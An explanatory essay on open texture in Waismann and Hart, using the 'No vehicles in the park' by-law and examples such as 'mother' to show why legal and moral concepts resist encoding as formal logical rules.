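# Open texture: why moral and legal concepts resist encoding as formal rules

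## What does it take to write a norm as a logical rule?

Open texture is the possibility that an unforeseen case will leave it unclear whether a concept applies, however carefully the concept was defined. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in 1945, and H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, brought it into the theory of law. Open texture differs from vagueness, which is uncertainty about borderline cases of a familiar kind, such as a man who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. A word can have open texture even if people have had no trouble applying it so far, because the next object may be of a kind nobody had in mind.

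Open texture matters in practice when someone tries to write laws or moral principles as formulas that a computer can apply. Researchers have been doing this with statutes since the 1980s, at first as logic programs. A formula needs a definite yes or no for every condition in it, and an open-textured concept may not provide one.

The standard example is the park by-law "No vehicles in the park". Hart posed it in 1958, and *No Vehicles in the Park* (1999) describes how legal theorists have been inventing variations on it since. The by-law is about as short and plain as a norm can be, so it is a fair test of what encoding involves.

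### The by-law as a formula

In first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "not" and "if", the by-law becomes:

∀x (Vehicle(x) ∧ InPark(x) → Forbidden(x))

The norm "No vehicles in the park" can be written as "For every x, if x is a vehicle and x is in the park, then x is forbidden." Vehicle, InPark and Forbidden are predicates, symbols that are true or false of a thing. Engineers write rules of this form for real machines. *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning with Applications onto Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes a rule that, for every x, if x is a vehicle and a pedestrian occupies an intersection on its path, then x must stop.

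In first-order logic, only a predicate's extension matters, meaning the set of things it is true of. The Open Logic Project's textbook chapter *Extensionality* illustrates this with a predicate H(x) that is true only of Aristotle, the number π, and every top-F key on every piano ever made, and H is still a valid predicate. The English word inside "Vehicle(x)" therefore has no effect on what can be inferred, and renaming the predicate Q17 would leave the same inferences valid. Whoever writes the formula assumes that someone has sorted, or will sort, the world's objects into vehicles and everything else.

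A condition is sufficient for a result if it guarantees the result, and necessary if the result cannot occur without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* illustrates a condition that is both with the traditional definition of Cockneys as all and only those born within the sound of Bow Bells. The park formula states only a sufficient condition. Being a vehicle in the park is enough to make a thing forbidden, but another by-law may forbid a bonfire.

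"Forbidden(x)" is a slight cheat, since what the council forbids is bringing the thing in, and not the thing. Deontic logic, the logic of "must", "must not" and "may", as the Jersey Legislative Drafting Office's *Guides to formal logic for legislative drafters* gloss it, handles this with operators that attach to whole sentences. O p means that p is obligatory, and "p is forbidden" is short for O ¬p: it is obligatory that not p. The by-law then reads:

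∀x (Vehicle(x) → O ¬InPark(x))

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) notes, people can violate obligations, so p does not follow from O p (p is obligatory). Logicians therefore keep "obligatory" apart from "true". In a survey in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022), Diogo Sasdelli shows how to do without the operator O. He renders the German rule against crossing a continuous road line as an ordinary first-order formula whose conclusion is Vio(x), "x violated the law". One of its conditions is V(y), where y is what the person x is operating, and he explains V only as "is a vehicle".

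Encoding norms in logical notation can introduce a contradiction that the original norms do not contain. Steen and Fuenmayor (2022), in *Bridging between LegalRuleML and TPTP for Automated Normative Reasoning*, illustrate this with Chisholm's paradox, which has four sentences: you ought to help your neighbours; if you help them, you ought to tell them you are coming; if you do not help them, you ought not to tell them; and you do not help them. These sentences are compatible. With O for "ought", h for helping and t for telling, one natural encoding is O h, O(h → t), ¬h → O ¬t, and ¬h. The first two formulas yield O t, and the last two yield O ¬t. Standard deontic logic has a principle that obligations never conflict, so the encoding is inconsistent and every formula follows from it, including an obligation to kill the neighbours. Logicians have built systems that avoid this clash by putting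 the condition inside the operator, though none yet escapes every paradox of this family. This obstacle concerns the words "ought" and "if". Even a perfect deontic logic would not settle what falls under the predicate Vehicle(x).

### Classifying and deducing

Applying any rule takes a classification step, in which someone decides whether the facts fall under the rule's predicates, and a deduction step, in which the result follows from the rule and the classified facts. Lawyers call this the legal syllogism. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) follows the legal theorist Robert Alexy in describing it as a major premise that states the rule, a minor premise that classifies the facts, and a conclusion by modus ponens, the inference from "if A then B" and "A" to "B".

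If a car, c, is parked on the grass, someone supplies the facts Vehicle(c) and InPark(c). The deduction then consists only of substituting c for x in the rule, observing that both conditions hold, and concluding Forbidden(c).

If b is a bicycle and someone supplies Vehicle(b), the same two lines give Forbidden(b). If someone supplies ¬Vehicle(b) instead, nothing follows about whether the bicycle is forbidden, because the formula gives only a sufficient condition. An encoder who wants the answer "not forbidden" has to add either an "only if" or a convention that whatever the program cannot prove counts as false. Neither addition helps anyone decide whether a bicycle is a vehicle.

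The deduction for a child's toy car, t, has the same form and is no harder. If Vehicle(t), the toy is forbidden, and if ¬Vehicle(t), nothing follows. The three cases differ in how readily people agree on the minor premise. They agree at once about the car, may argue about the bicycle, and may find the question silly for the toy, although it has four wheels and "car" is part of its name.

COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, gives the example of a visitor who arrives at the park by scooter, reads the sign, reasons that it probably covers only vehicles that threaten the safety of passers-by, and rides in. A police officer fines him. The two could agree on the formula and on every rule of inference, but the visitor's argument has ¬Vehicle(s) as a premise and the officer's has Vehicle(s). A program that checked both arguments for logical errors would find none.

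The other condition, InPark(x), also requires classification. It is unclear whether a car with its front wheels over the boundary is in the park, or whether a helicopter hovering above the bandstand is. Still, most of the difficulty in this by-law comes from "vehicle".

### Defining the predicate by other predicates

The obvious remedy is a definition. Suppose the council adds that a vehicle is a wheeled device for transport:

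∀x (Vehicle(x) ↔ Wheeled(x) ∧ Device(x) ∧ ForTransport(x))

The double arrow means "if and only if", so each condition on the right is necessary and together they are sufficient. To decide whether a bicycle is a vehicle, we now only have to check whether it has wheels, is a device and is for transport. A bicycle meets all three conditions, so the rule bans it. The rule also bans pushchairs and wheelchairs, which the council probably did not intend. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), a paper that applies Hart's theory to AI alignment, lists bicycles, roller skates and baby strollers as things that seem to fit the definition of a vehicle but seem unreasonable to exclude. The rule does not ban hovercraft, because they have no wheels.

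The toy car has wheels, but it is unclear whether it is for transport. A toy the size of a matchbox carries nothing. A battery-powered one that a four-year-old sits in does carry somebody across the lawn, though the child is not trying to get anywhere. The dispute has moved from "vehicle" to "transport" and is no easier to settle. The council could add the condition Motorised(x), which would exclude the ordinary bicycle and include the motorised wheelchair, but people could still disagree about a bicycle whose motor helps only while the rider pedals.

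Each new predicate needs either its own definition or someone to judge it case by case. A chain of definitions cannot go on forever, and a circular one is no use, so the encoded rules always use some predicates that they do not define. The truth of these undefined predicates has to come from outside the rules, from a clerk's tick in a box, a sensor or a database.

Lukas Westhofen and colleagues, engineers at the German Aerospace Center, report in the workshop proceedings that they ran into this with the German road traffic rules. They treated "vehicle" as observable, that is, they assumed the car's perception system would recognise one. They write that they must then either justify that assumption or ask the lawyers for detailed definitions of the concepts used to define a vehicle, such as "machine" and "transportation". Engineers and lawyers may also apply the word to different things. An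 engineer may train the perception system only on pictures of wheeled vehicles, while the lawyer assumes that a vehicle need not have wheels.

Westhofen and colleagues formalised 111 rules relevant to motorway driving, using more than 600 terms. Fewer than 60 of those terms resisted complete formalisation, and about half of these were vague legal concepts. They made up less than a tenth of the vocabulary, but they recur, and only 62% of the formalised rules were complete. Even these figures understate the difficulty, because half of all the terms were observable entities, such as "vehicle", and the team assumed that these had already been classified.

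Definition is still useful. The council could define a vehicle as anything that the national licensing authority has registered for road use, and two clerks would then classify any object the same way by looking it up. But the definition may not match what the council had in mind, since it would allow someone to ride an unregistered quad bike across the flower beds. Silverman, who built a small rule-based program for this ordinance, concluded that further definition would reduce its open texture only to some degree. His program could not distinguish an ordinary vehicle from a statue of one. A programmer could have added a predicate for statues, but only after anticipating that case.

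### What the encoder is after

People who encode norms have specific gains in mind, even though the formula leaves so much to the person who supplies the premises that it may look like a pedantic restatement of the by-law.

People who formalise legal rules want the same answer each time. *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law* (2022) describes L4, an experimental language for legal rules, using an invented speed-limit regulation. The purpose of formalising the regulation is to state and prove assertions about its rules, such as that the same car on the same day and road always gets the same speed limit. An official reading the regulation on paper can hope this is true, but the formal version allows a proof that covers every car, day and road at once.

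Steen and Fuenmayor explain that an automated theorem prover takes a set of assumptions and a conjecture and tries to prove that the conjecture follows from the assumptions. In automated driving, the demand for formal rules comes from regulators. Westhofen and colleagues cite a United Nations regulation that requires automated lane-keeping systems to comply with the traffic rules of the country where they operate. Showing compliance takes more test runs than any lawyer could watch, so a program has to judge them, and the rules have to be in a form it can evaluate.

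People who write laws as formal rules also want to find conflicts and gaps before a citizen does. Heydari and Leowald build on Catala, a programming language for statutes. A Catala program reports one kind of error when two exceptions to a rule apply at once and another when no provision covers the case. They report that work in Catala has exposed a bug in the software that computes French family benefits.

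These gains depend on the classification step. Suppose a second by-law obliges ambulances to drive to any casualty, including one in the park. An ambulance called there would then have an obligation to be in the park and an obligation not to be. A theorem prover is good at finding such conflicts, but it will find this one only if someone has entered the premise that ambulances are vehicles. The guarantee of uniform answers has the same limit. If one clerk enters Vehicle(b) for bicycles and the next enters ¬Vehicle(b), the program will treat two cyclists differently even though all its inferences are valid.

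Heydari and Leowald accept this and divide the law accordingly. They hold that a formal system can certify the final result for deadline calculations, tax computations and eligibility rules. For tests such as reasonableness, it can certify only that the argument covers every required step and that the steps connect, and people can still dispute the premises. This division is attractive, but it is not obvious that it can be drawn in advance, because an eligibility rule may depend on who counts as a "resident" or a "dependant", and those words raise the same difficulty as "vehicle".

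Open texture could affect the project of writing norms as formulas in three ways. It might defeat the project, if even the ordinary car is a clear case only because of something that no formula contains. It might limit the project, if there is a stable body of norms whose predicates are safe to encode and another that encoders should leave alone. Or it might only show where a person must decide. In that case, the undefined predicates are a list of the decisions still to make, and a formula that displays them is better than prose that does not.

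## What did Waismann mean by open texture?

Friedrich Waismann (1896–1959) was an Austrian mathematician and philosopher. In Vienna he worked closely with Ludwig Wittgenstein and belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group that wanted to model philosophy on science. He emigrated to Britain in the late 1930s and taught at Cambridge and then Oxford. *Verifiability* (1945, reprinted 1968) was his reply to another philosopher at a symposium on what it takes to establish that a statement is true. In it he introduced open texture to explain why observation never completely establishes a statement's truth.

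### The theory under attack

The Vienna Circle held that a statement has meaning only if some observation could show it to be true or false. Moritz Schlick, who led the Circle, wrote that "the meaning of a proposition is the method of its verification". Waismann published an almost identical sentence in German in 1930 (quoted in Thornton, 2023, *Closing In on Open Texture*), but by 1945 he was arguing against this view.

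If the meaning of "There is a cat next door" is the method of checking it, then it should be possible to replace the statement with the observations that would verify it: a cat-like shape, the feel of fur, a purr. Phenomenalists believed that every statement about material things could be translated in this way into statements about sense experience, with no loss of meaning. Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann’s Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, identifies this belief as Waismann's target. In a simplified form, the translation would be:

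CatNextDoor ↔ O₁ ∧ O₂ ∧ … ∧ Oₙ

Each O reports one observation. The translation works only if the list ends and nothing further can count against the statement once every item is true. The definition of a vehicle as a wheeled device for transport has the same form, so the argument about cats is also relevant to by-laws.

### The cat, the friend and the gold

Suppose someone goes next door, sees the cat, strokes it and hears it purr. Every observation on the list is true. The creature then grows to a gigantic size, or it turns out that under certain conditions it comes back to life after dying. Waismann thinks the meaning of "cat" doesn't settle whether this is a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties. People have used the word without ever having to decide whether a thing that revives is a cat.

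In Waismann's second example, I see a friend across the way and walk over to shake his hand, but he disappears. I conclude that I was suffering from a delusion. A few seconds later he is back, and I can grasp his hand. *Rethinking Hart* (Zeifert, 2020) quotes the passage, which breaks off with "What then?" My conclusion that I was deluded had seemed reasonable but now looks doubtful, and going back to my first belief, that my friend was really there, means ignoring the disappearance.

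Waismann thinks scientific terms have open texture too, not just everyday words like "cat" and "friend". His third example is gold, which a chemist of his day could define by the characteristic lines in its spectrum. Suppose a substance looks like gold and satisfies all the chemical tests for gold, but gives off a new sort of radiation. Waismann concedes that such things do not happen, "but they might happen", and he thinks that possibility is enough to show that the definition does not settle every case. We defined gold to distinguish it from other metals and from alloys. The definition did that, so nobody asked about other ways a substance might differ from gold.

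Waismann's general argument starts from the premise that a description of a material thing is never complete, because one can always add another detail. A definition of an empirical term therefore covers the possibilities its author thought of, but cannot mention every detail that might turn out to matter to the term's use. So no finite set of observations conclusively verifies a statement that contains the term. Waismann concluded that we should speak of observations as strengthening or weakening such statements, not as proving or disproving them.

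Waismann attributed open texture to most empirical concepts, but not to mathematical ones. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody can verify it by checking every even number, but the definitions of "even" and "prime" leave no doubt about which numbers they cover. Having endless cases to check therefore does not by itself show that a concept has open texture.

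Waismann's German term was *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts. The philosopher William Kneale suggested "open texture" as the English version. Thornton calls this a mistranslation because it drops "of concepts" and so encouraged later writers to apply the phrase to other things, such as laws. This may explain some later confusion, but Waismann accepted Kneale's phrase and himself wrote of "the open texture of a concept".

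### Does the argument follow?

As Margalit summarizes the argument in *Open Texture*, we cannot envisage every situation in which we might apply a term, so no set of rules can determine its application in all of them.

Stated so briefly, the argument has a gap. A definition can cover cases that its author never imagined. "Anything heavier than ten kilograms" applies to machines that nobody has invented yet, and "even" applies to numbers that nobody has written down. But the author cannot guarantee that people will accept the definition's answers in such cases as correct uses of the word. Waismann's wording allows for this, since he says that an unforeseen situation may make us modify our definition.

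Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, define a natural-language predicate P as having open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of P nor any non-linguistic fact determines whether P holds of *a*. Established use includes any attempts to stipulate a meaning. A case can be new or surprising without showing open texture, because the established use of the word and the facts about the object may together settle whether the word applies.

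### Vagueness can be cured

Waismann contrasted "gold" with "heap" and "pink", which are vague. He said that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture. Shapiro and Roberts illustrate such a rule with "tall". We could agree to call a man tall if and only if his height is at least 1.835 metres, which would settle every borderline case. This works because we already know that the doubt is about height. With "gold", we do not know which property the next doubt will concern, so we do not know where to draw the line.

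Waismann therefore described open texture as something like the possibility of vagueness. Ogleznev compares it to the possibility of error, which is not itself a type of error. Just as correcting one mistake does not make a person infallible, a more accurate rule for "gold" does not prevent later doubts about what counts as gold.

This contrast is right but easy to overstate. If the radiating metal turned up tomorrow, chemists could decide whether to call it gold. Shapiro and Roberts describe this and two other ways of dealing with a new case, in which the word may acquire a wider and a narrower sense, or people may coin new words. So people can settle each doubt once it arises, but more accurate rules cannot settle all of them in advance. The rule for "tall" also leaves some doubt. People are about a centimetre taller in the morning than in the evening, so a man could count as tall in the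 morning but not in the evening, and the rule does not say when to measure him.

### Testing the claim on "mother"

Simon Blackburn's *Oxford Dictionary of Philosophy*, quoted by Shapiro and Roberts, gives a more realistic example than gigantic cats. The word "mother" is not vague in ordinary use, but technology can separate the woman who produces the egg, the woman who carries the foetus and the woman who brings up the child. Blackburn thinks it is then fruitless to ask which of them is the real mother, because the word is not adapted to the new circumstances.

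The example supports Waismann on the main point. Before egg donation, people could say who had given birth to a child and had no reason to ask separately who had produced the egg. Shapiro and Roberts attribute the difficulty with the new case to a failed presupposition, since speakers had assumed that the same woman did both. The difficulty did not come from a boundary that speakers had left vague. Shapiro and Roberts do not claim that all open texture arises in this way. Adoption and stepfamilies had already separated upbringing from the other two roles, and speakers had coped by adding the terms "adoptive mother" and "stepmother".

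The example also shows that open texture has a partial remedy. A clinic can use "biological mother" and "gestational mother" in its records instead of "mother". This doesn't help people who have to apply an older text. If a will leaves a house to "the child's mother", someone has to choose between the two women, and even complete facts about the egg and the pregnancy don't determine which one the word refers to.

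"Gold" is a more doubtful example of open texture than "mother". Many philosophers, following Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, hold that words such as "gold" refer to natural kinds, divisions that exist in nature whether or not we have found them. On this view, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the samples we call gold, which chemists now identify by atomic number. Whether the radiating metal is gold would then be something for chemists to discover rather than for speakers to decide.

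Shapiro and Roberts do not take sides on the metaphysics, but they doubt that it removes open texture. The sciences deal only with worlds fairly like ours, and it is unclear what makes a word a natural-kind term or whose intentions count. People also classify for many purposes, so a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce while a biologist groups them with oranges. Even if the objection succeeds for gold, it helps little with a by-law. Shapiro and Roberts find open texture intuitively right for artefacts such as cars, chairs and houses, and chairs have no hidden nature for scientists to discover.

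### Other kinds of unclarity

Writers often use "open texture" for any difficulty in applying a word. Several of these difficulties have different causes and call for different treatment.

A word is ambiguous if it has more than one established meaning. In "Meet me at the bank", "bank" could mean a riverbank or a financial institution, and the speaker can clear this up by saying which she meant. The man with the gigantic cat cannot do this, because he meant "cat" in its ordinary sense, and that sense doesn't settle whether the animal is a cat. But open texture can lead to ambiguity. If chemists applied "gold" to the radiating metal and jewellers refused to, the word would then have two senses.

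Wittgenstein used the term "family resemblance" for concepts whose instances share overlapping features but no single defining one. His example was "game". Chess, football and patience are all games, but it is hard to find a feature that all games have and nothing else has. It can still be clear whether such a concept applies in every case anyone meets, since nobody doubts that patience is a game. A concept can also have open texture without being a family resemblance concept. On Waismann's account, "gold" has open texture even though it has a one-line definition.

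Defeasibility concerns the conclusion of a rule. Suppose the rule is that anyone who makes a promise must keep it. A woman promises to meet a friend for lunch and on the way finds a child drowning in a pond. She made a promise, so the rule's condition holds, but most people think she may break it. An exception defeats the conclusion that she must keep it. In a case of open texture, we would be unsure whether she had promised at all.

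"Democracy" is the usual example of an essentially contested concept, a term that the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced in the 1950s. Two people may know everything about a country that holds fair elections and mistreats its minorities, and still disagree about whether it is a democracy. They disagree because "democracy" is a term of praise and they differ about what deserves the praise, not because the case is new to them. By contrast, users of "mother" could agree for centuries, until reproductive technology changed.

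A single word may have several of these features at once, but someone encoding a rule handles them differently. An ambiguous word needs two predicates, a vague one may need a threshold, and a defeasible rule needs a list of exceptions. None of these fixes guarantees an answer for an object of a kind that nobody has considered.

### Disputes over Waismann's account

Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, traces the idea to Wittgenstein. Waismann published first, but he had access to drafts of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* and had heard him present related ideas. Ben-Yami finds that one of Waismann's key examples derives closely from Wittgenstein's work. This is probably the vanishing friend, since the *Investigations* describes a chair that disappears when someone goes to fetch it and then seems to return.

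Ben-Yami argues that Wittgenstein's version is also the better one. He complains, among other things, that Waismann does not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The cat example does mix them. Waismann asks whether I can be absolutely certain that my statement was true, which is a question about what I know. If I unscrewed the cat and found a motor, I would learn that I had been mistaken, but the meaning of "cat" would not be in doubt. He then asks whether we should say that a new species has come into being, which is a question about the word. J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher writing at about the same time, separated the two. In a passage that Ogleznev quotes, Austin imagines that a bird we have correctly identified as a goldfinch explodes, or quotes Virginia Woolf. Austin thinks we would not say that we had been wrong to call it a goldfinch; rather,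 "we don't know what to say".

This criticism damages Waismann's presentation more than his idea. Shapiro and Roberts advise readers not to put much weight on his talk of verification, and their definition does not mention knowledge. The distinction still matters to anyone designing a system, because a better camera can help settle whether an object is a real cat or a toy one, but not what to call an object that everyone can see clearly and nobody knows how to classify.

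Ben-Yami also objects that Waismann seems to think only definitions draw boundaries. People learn "cat" mostly from examples and correction, and they go on to agree about many animals that no definition has prepared them for. A gap in the definition is therefore not always a gap in the concept. This is a good objection to Waismann's view of language, but it doesn't make encoding easier. A program that applies a written definition lacks the shared practice that lets people settle cases the definition leaves open, so a formal predicate may have more gaps than the word it stands for.

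Ben-Yami's remaining objections concern vagueness. Waismann describes a vague word as one that people use in a fluctuating way, but "pink" would still be vague even if everyone agreed on which shades were borderline. Ben-Yami therefore also rejects the description of open texture as the possibility of vagueness.

Ogleznev defends that description and gives it a stronger reading. He holds that open texture is internal to an empirical concept, and that we can know this before any odd case appears. On the more common reading, open texture comes from outside the concept, when something unexpected appears. If Ogleznev is right, even a person who knew every object that would ever exist could not write an exhaustive definition, because the same object can raise a new doubt in a new context.

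It is hard to see what would establish such a strong claim. Waismann himself said that some empirical concepts lack open texture, and Ogleznev notes that Kyle Wallace proposed several classes of closed concepts in 1972, including terms of measurement. Ogleznev also grants that we can complete a definition by setting necessary and sufficient conditions. If circumstances change, we may then decide to change the definition, and the concept with it. This concession matters for law and programming, where people often close a term by decision, as the council would by tying "vehicle" to the licensing register. The decision does not settle whether the term still means what it did before.

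### The consequence for a predicate

A finite definition can be right for every case so far and still leave the next one undecided. Suppose that a programmer, working before egg donation, has to define the predicate Mother(x, y), "x is the mother of y", for children whom nobody has adopted. Four definitions are available:

1. Mother(x, y) ↔ GaveBirth(x, y)
2. Mother(x, y) ↔ ProducedEgg(x, y)
3. Mother(x, y) ↔ GaveBirth(x, y) ∧ ProducedEgg(x, y)
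4. Mother(x, y) ↔ GaveBirth(x, y) ∨ ProducedEgg(x, y)

All four give the same answer for every child born up to that time, so testing them against past births can't show which is correct. Then one woman gives birth to a child from another woman's egg. The first definition makes the woman who gave birth the mother, and the second makes it the donor. The third gives the child no mother, and the fourth gives it two. Each program returns an answer, but the earlier use of "mother" supports all four equally, so it doesn't settle which answer applies the word correctly.

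A definition may also give no answer if the doubt moves to one of its own predicates, as it moved from "vehicle" to "transport". Mitochondrial donation raises such a doubt about ProducedEgg(x, y), even though the predicate looks purely biological. Doctors take the nucleus from one woman's egg and put it into another woman's egg, whose own nucleus they have removed. The clinic knows exactly what each woman contributed, but not which one to record as the woman who produced the egg.

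## What did Hart make of open texture in law?

H. L. A. Hart (1907–1992) practised as a barrister before he turned to legal philosophy. He first wrote about unclear cases in a 1957 lecture at Harvard, and returned to them in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He introduced the park by-law in the lecture but, as Zeifert points out, did not use the phrase "open texture" there. He used it in the book and credited Waismann in a note. Waismann had asked whether observation can ever establish a statement, while Hart asked how general rules can guide people and what officials do when a rule gives no clear answer.

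### The core and the penumbra

Hart published the lecture as *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). In it he defended a view he shared with the English legal theorists Jeremy Bentham and John Austin, that what the law is and what it ought to be are different questions. One challenge to this view drew on the American legal realists, a loose group of the 1930s who studied how courts actually decide cases. They had shown that judges often cannot derive a decision from the words of a rule. Critics inferred that judges must then consult some view of what the law ought to be, so nobody can keep the two questions apart.

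Hart used the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. He argued that people could not use a general word to communicate a rule unless it had some standard instances that nobody doubts. These make up its "core of settled meaning". Around the core is a penumbra of debatable cases, each of which shares some features with the standard case and lacks others. A bicycle, for example, carries a person along the paths but has no engine, while an aeroplane has an engine but is not normally something people drive on land. The facts about a toy car do not settle whether it is a vehicle for the purpose of the rule, so someone has to decide and take responsibility for the decision.

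Hart concluded that applying a rule in the penumbra cannot be a matter of deduction. He did not think deduction classifies the ordinary car either, since he says in the same lecture that "logic is silent on how to classify particulars". But everyone agrees that the car is a vehicle, whereas someone has to argue that the toy is or is not one.

Hart agreed that judges should decide penumbral cases in the light of social aims, but he denied that this merges what the law is with what it ought to be, since neither the aims nor the "ought" need be moral. A poisoner whose victim survives may say that he ought to have given her a second dose, and a judge under the Nazis could choose a sentence intelligently with the aim of keeping people afraid. Hart also thought that treating these aims as part of the rule would make every legal question look penumbral, when "even if there are borderlines, there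 must first be lines". Lon Fuller replied, as Schauer explains in *Vehicles in the Park* (2008), by denying that language alone could fix the core.

### Ignorance of fact and indeterminacy of aim

Chapter VII of Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961), "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", begins with two ways of teaching a child a rule. One father takes off his hat in church and tells his son to watch. The son has to guess whether it matters which hand he uses, or whether he puts the hat under the seat. Another father says that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering a church. This seems to remove the guesswork, since the boy only has to recognise hats and churches.

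Hart thinks the improvement is real but limited. In an unfamiliar case, the words of a rule guide people much as the first father's example does. "No vehicles in the park" points to the ordinary car, and the official has to ask whether the new object resembles it "sufficiently" in "relevant" respects. Rules of interpretation can reduce the doubt but cannot eliminate it, because they contain general words too. Hart sees this borderline uncertainty as a drawback that comes with using general classifying words for matters of fact.

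He then gives a reason that does not depend on language. We should not want a rule so detailed that it settles every case in advance, even if we could write one, because "we are men, not gods". Human lawmakers have two connected handicaps: relative ignorance of fact and relative indeterminacy of aim.

Ignorance of fact is the more familiar handicap. Nobody knows which combinations of features the future will bring. If the world had a finite number of features, and we knew all of them and all the ways they could combine, we could decide in advance what to do about each combination. Thirty yes-or-no features would produce over a billion combinations, but a lawmaker could still in principle decide them all, and applying the law would then mean looking up the answer. Hart says that such a world, unlike ours, would be fit for "mechanical" jurisprudence.

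Indeterminacy of aim follows from this ignorance. Suppose the council passes the by-law to keep the park peaceful, with cars, buses and motorcycles in mind. It has decided that peace and quiet is worth the inconvenience of keeping these out. Then a child drives a small electric toy car across the lawn. Hart says the council's aim is indeterminate here because nobody has settled whether to give up some of the peace for children who enjoy such toys.

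The council's preference for a quiet park over convenience for motorists does not settle whether it would accept slightly more noise to allow toy cars. Two councillors who voted for the by-law for the same reason could disagree about this. Measuring the noise of the toy's motor would not resolve their disagreement, because they may agree on how loud the motor is but differ about how much a child's pleasure is worth. Deciding whether to allow the toy makes the rule's aim more definite and settles what "vehicle" means in this rule.

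This handicap remains even if the wording is precise. Suppose the by-law forbids any self-propelled machine that carries a person. The electric toy clearly falls under it, but the council has still never considered whether it wants to keep children's toys out of the park. An encoder can therefore define a predicate precisely enough to give a definite answer, but that answer may be one that nobody chose.

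Hart leaves it unclear who should make the choice. Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, notices that Hart keeps writing "we", as in we frame the rule, our aim is indeterminate, and we settle the question. This wording suits a council that rules on its own by-law, but usually a judge or a park warden applies a rule that somebody else made, and what they should do then depends on their proper role. If judges should only carry out the legislature's will, the judge should ask what the council would have said about toy cars, but Bix observes that Hart does not tell the judge to ask this.

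### The cost of a closed definition

Hart thought open texture was useful, though people sometimes treat it as a defect that better drafting should remove. In the 1958 lecture he explains why by describing a judge who tries to do without it. This judge thinks of a standard vehicle and notes that it is normally used on land, can carry a person and can propel itself. He then treats these three features as necessary and sufficient in every context. His definition forces him to count an electric toy car as a vehicle and to exclude bicycles and aeroplanes, whatever the consequences. Hart blames the judge's choice of definition. He rejects the charge that such a judge uses too much logic, because the judge has used no more than anyone else.

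Hart uses "formalism" for the attitude that hides or minimises the need for such choices once someone has laid down a rule. He concedes that formalists gain certainty, but says they do so by settling "in advance, but also in the dark" questions that people can settle reasonably only when they arise. A rigid ban on vehicles in the park, for example, keeps out the toy car that an official could have let in under less rigid wording. In the extreme case, which Hart calls the jurists' "heaven of concepts", a word must mean the same thing in every rule of the legal system. "Vehicle" would have one meaning in rules about parks, taxes and stolen property, although these rules have quite different purposes.

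Openness also has a disadvantage, because people can only predict how a court will apply an open rule, and they may learn that they broke it only after they have acted. Hart therefore describes every legal system as a compromise between people's need for rules that they can safely apply to themselves and officials' need for room to settle some questions later, when they know more.

According to Hart, how much lawmakers should leave open depends on the subject. Fixed rules work well when one easily identified fact nearly always outweighs everything else about a case. His clearest example is killing, because lawmakers can describe the few exceptions, such as self-defence, fairly simply. Fixed rules also suit conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, where either choice would work as long as everyone makes the same one. What counts as reasonable care depends on too many circumstances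 for a fixed rule, so the law sets a standard and lets courts work out what it requires. For example, stopping at a crossing to look and listen is usually sensible, but not when the passenger is bleeding to death and needs a hospital.

Anyone choosing which norms to encode should ask both whether people can recognise the condition and how many other facts could make them regret the result. A parking limit does better on this test than a duty to drive with care. But the test only separates better candidates from worse ones, since the by-law banning vehicles from the park looks like a good candidate until someone has to decide whether it covers a toy car.

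### Between formalism and rule-scepticism

Hart also argued against the opposite error, rule-scepticism, which holds that law consists only of courts' decisions and predictions of them, and that talk of rules disguises this. Karl Llewellyn, an American realist, wrote that rules matter so far as they help people predict what judges will do. Open texture can seem to support rule-scepticism. If a judge has to choose whether a toy car is a vehicle, perhaps the rule never binds judges.

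Hart calls a sceptic a "disappointed absolutist" if they expect rules to settle everything and, when rules don't, conclude that there are no rules. He replies that people may break a promise to visit a friend if someone dangerously ill needs them, but promises still bind them in other cases. He concludes that a rule ending in "unless …" is still a rule.

Some sceptics argue instead that the law is whatever a supreme court says it is, because the court has the last word. Hart compares the court to the official scorer of a game, whose rulings are final. If a drunk scorer records a run when the batsman has not moved, the run counts, but everyone can see that the scorer got it wrong, because the scoring rule has a settled core. If the only rule were that the scorer may record whatever he likes, he could not make a mistake, and the players would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's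 discretion". Like the ordinary scorer, a court has discretion where the rule is open, but its final decisions can still be wrong.

Hart calls formalism and rule-scepticism the "Scylla and Charybdis" of legal theory and places the truth between them. This middle position depends on a solid core, and critics have doubted that he has one. Shiner argues that Hart's own metaphors, taken seriously, make him the kind of formalist that chapter VII criticises. Phrases such as "hard core" and "settled meaning" do suggest that the words alone settle ordinary cases.

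Other passages count against this reading. Hart writes that plain cases only "seem" to need no interpretation, and that they are the familiar ones, on which people generally agree. Zeifert takes this to mean that the core comes from repeated use rather than a fixed literal meaning. That is the better reading of chapter VII, but it makes the core a less secure basis for encoding. If a car counts as a "vehicle" because people agree that it does in familiar contexts, they may not agree in an unfamiliar one.

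### Is this Waismann's idea?

Most of Hart's examples are much more ordinary than Waismann's gigantic cat and vanishing friend. As Bix says, Hart's lawmakers happened to be thinking about cars, and they could easily have imagined roller skates. If they had listed roller skates as permitted, this doubt would have disappeared. In Waismann's terms, the example shows that "vehicle" is vague but not that it has open texture.

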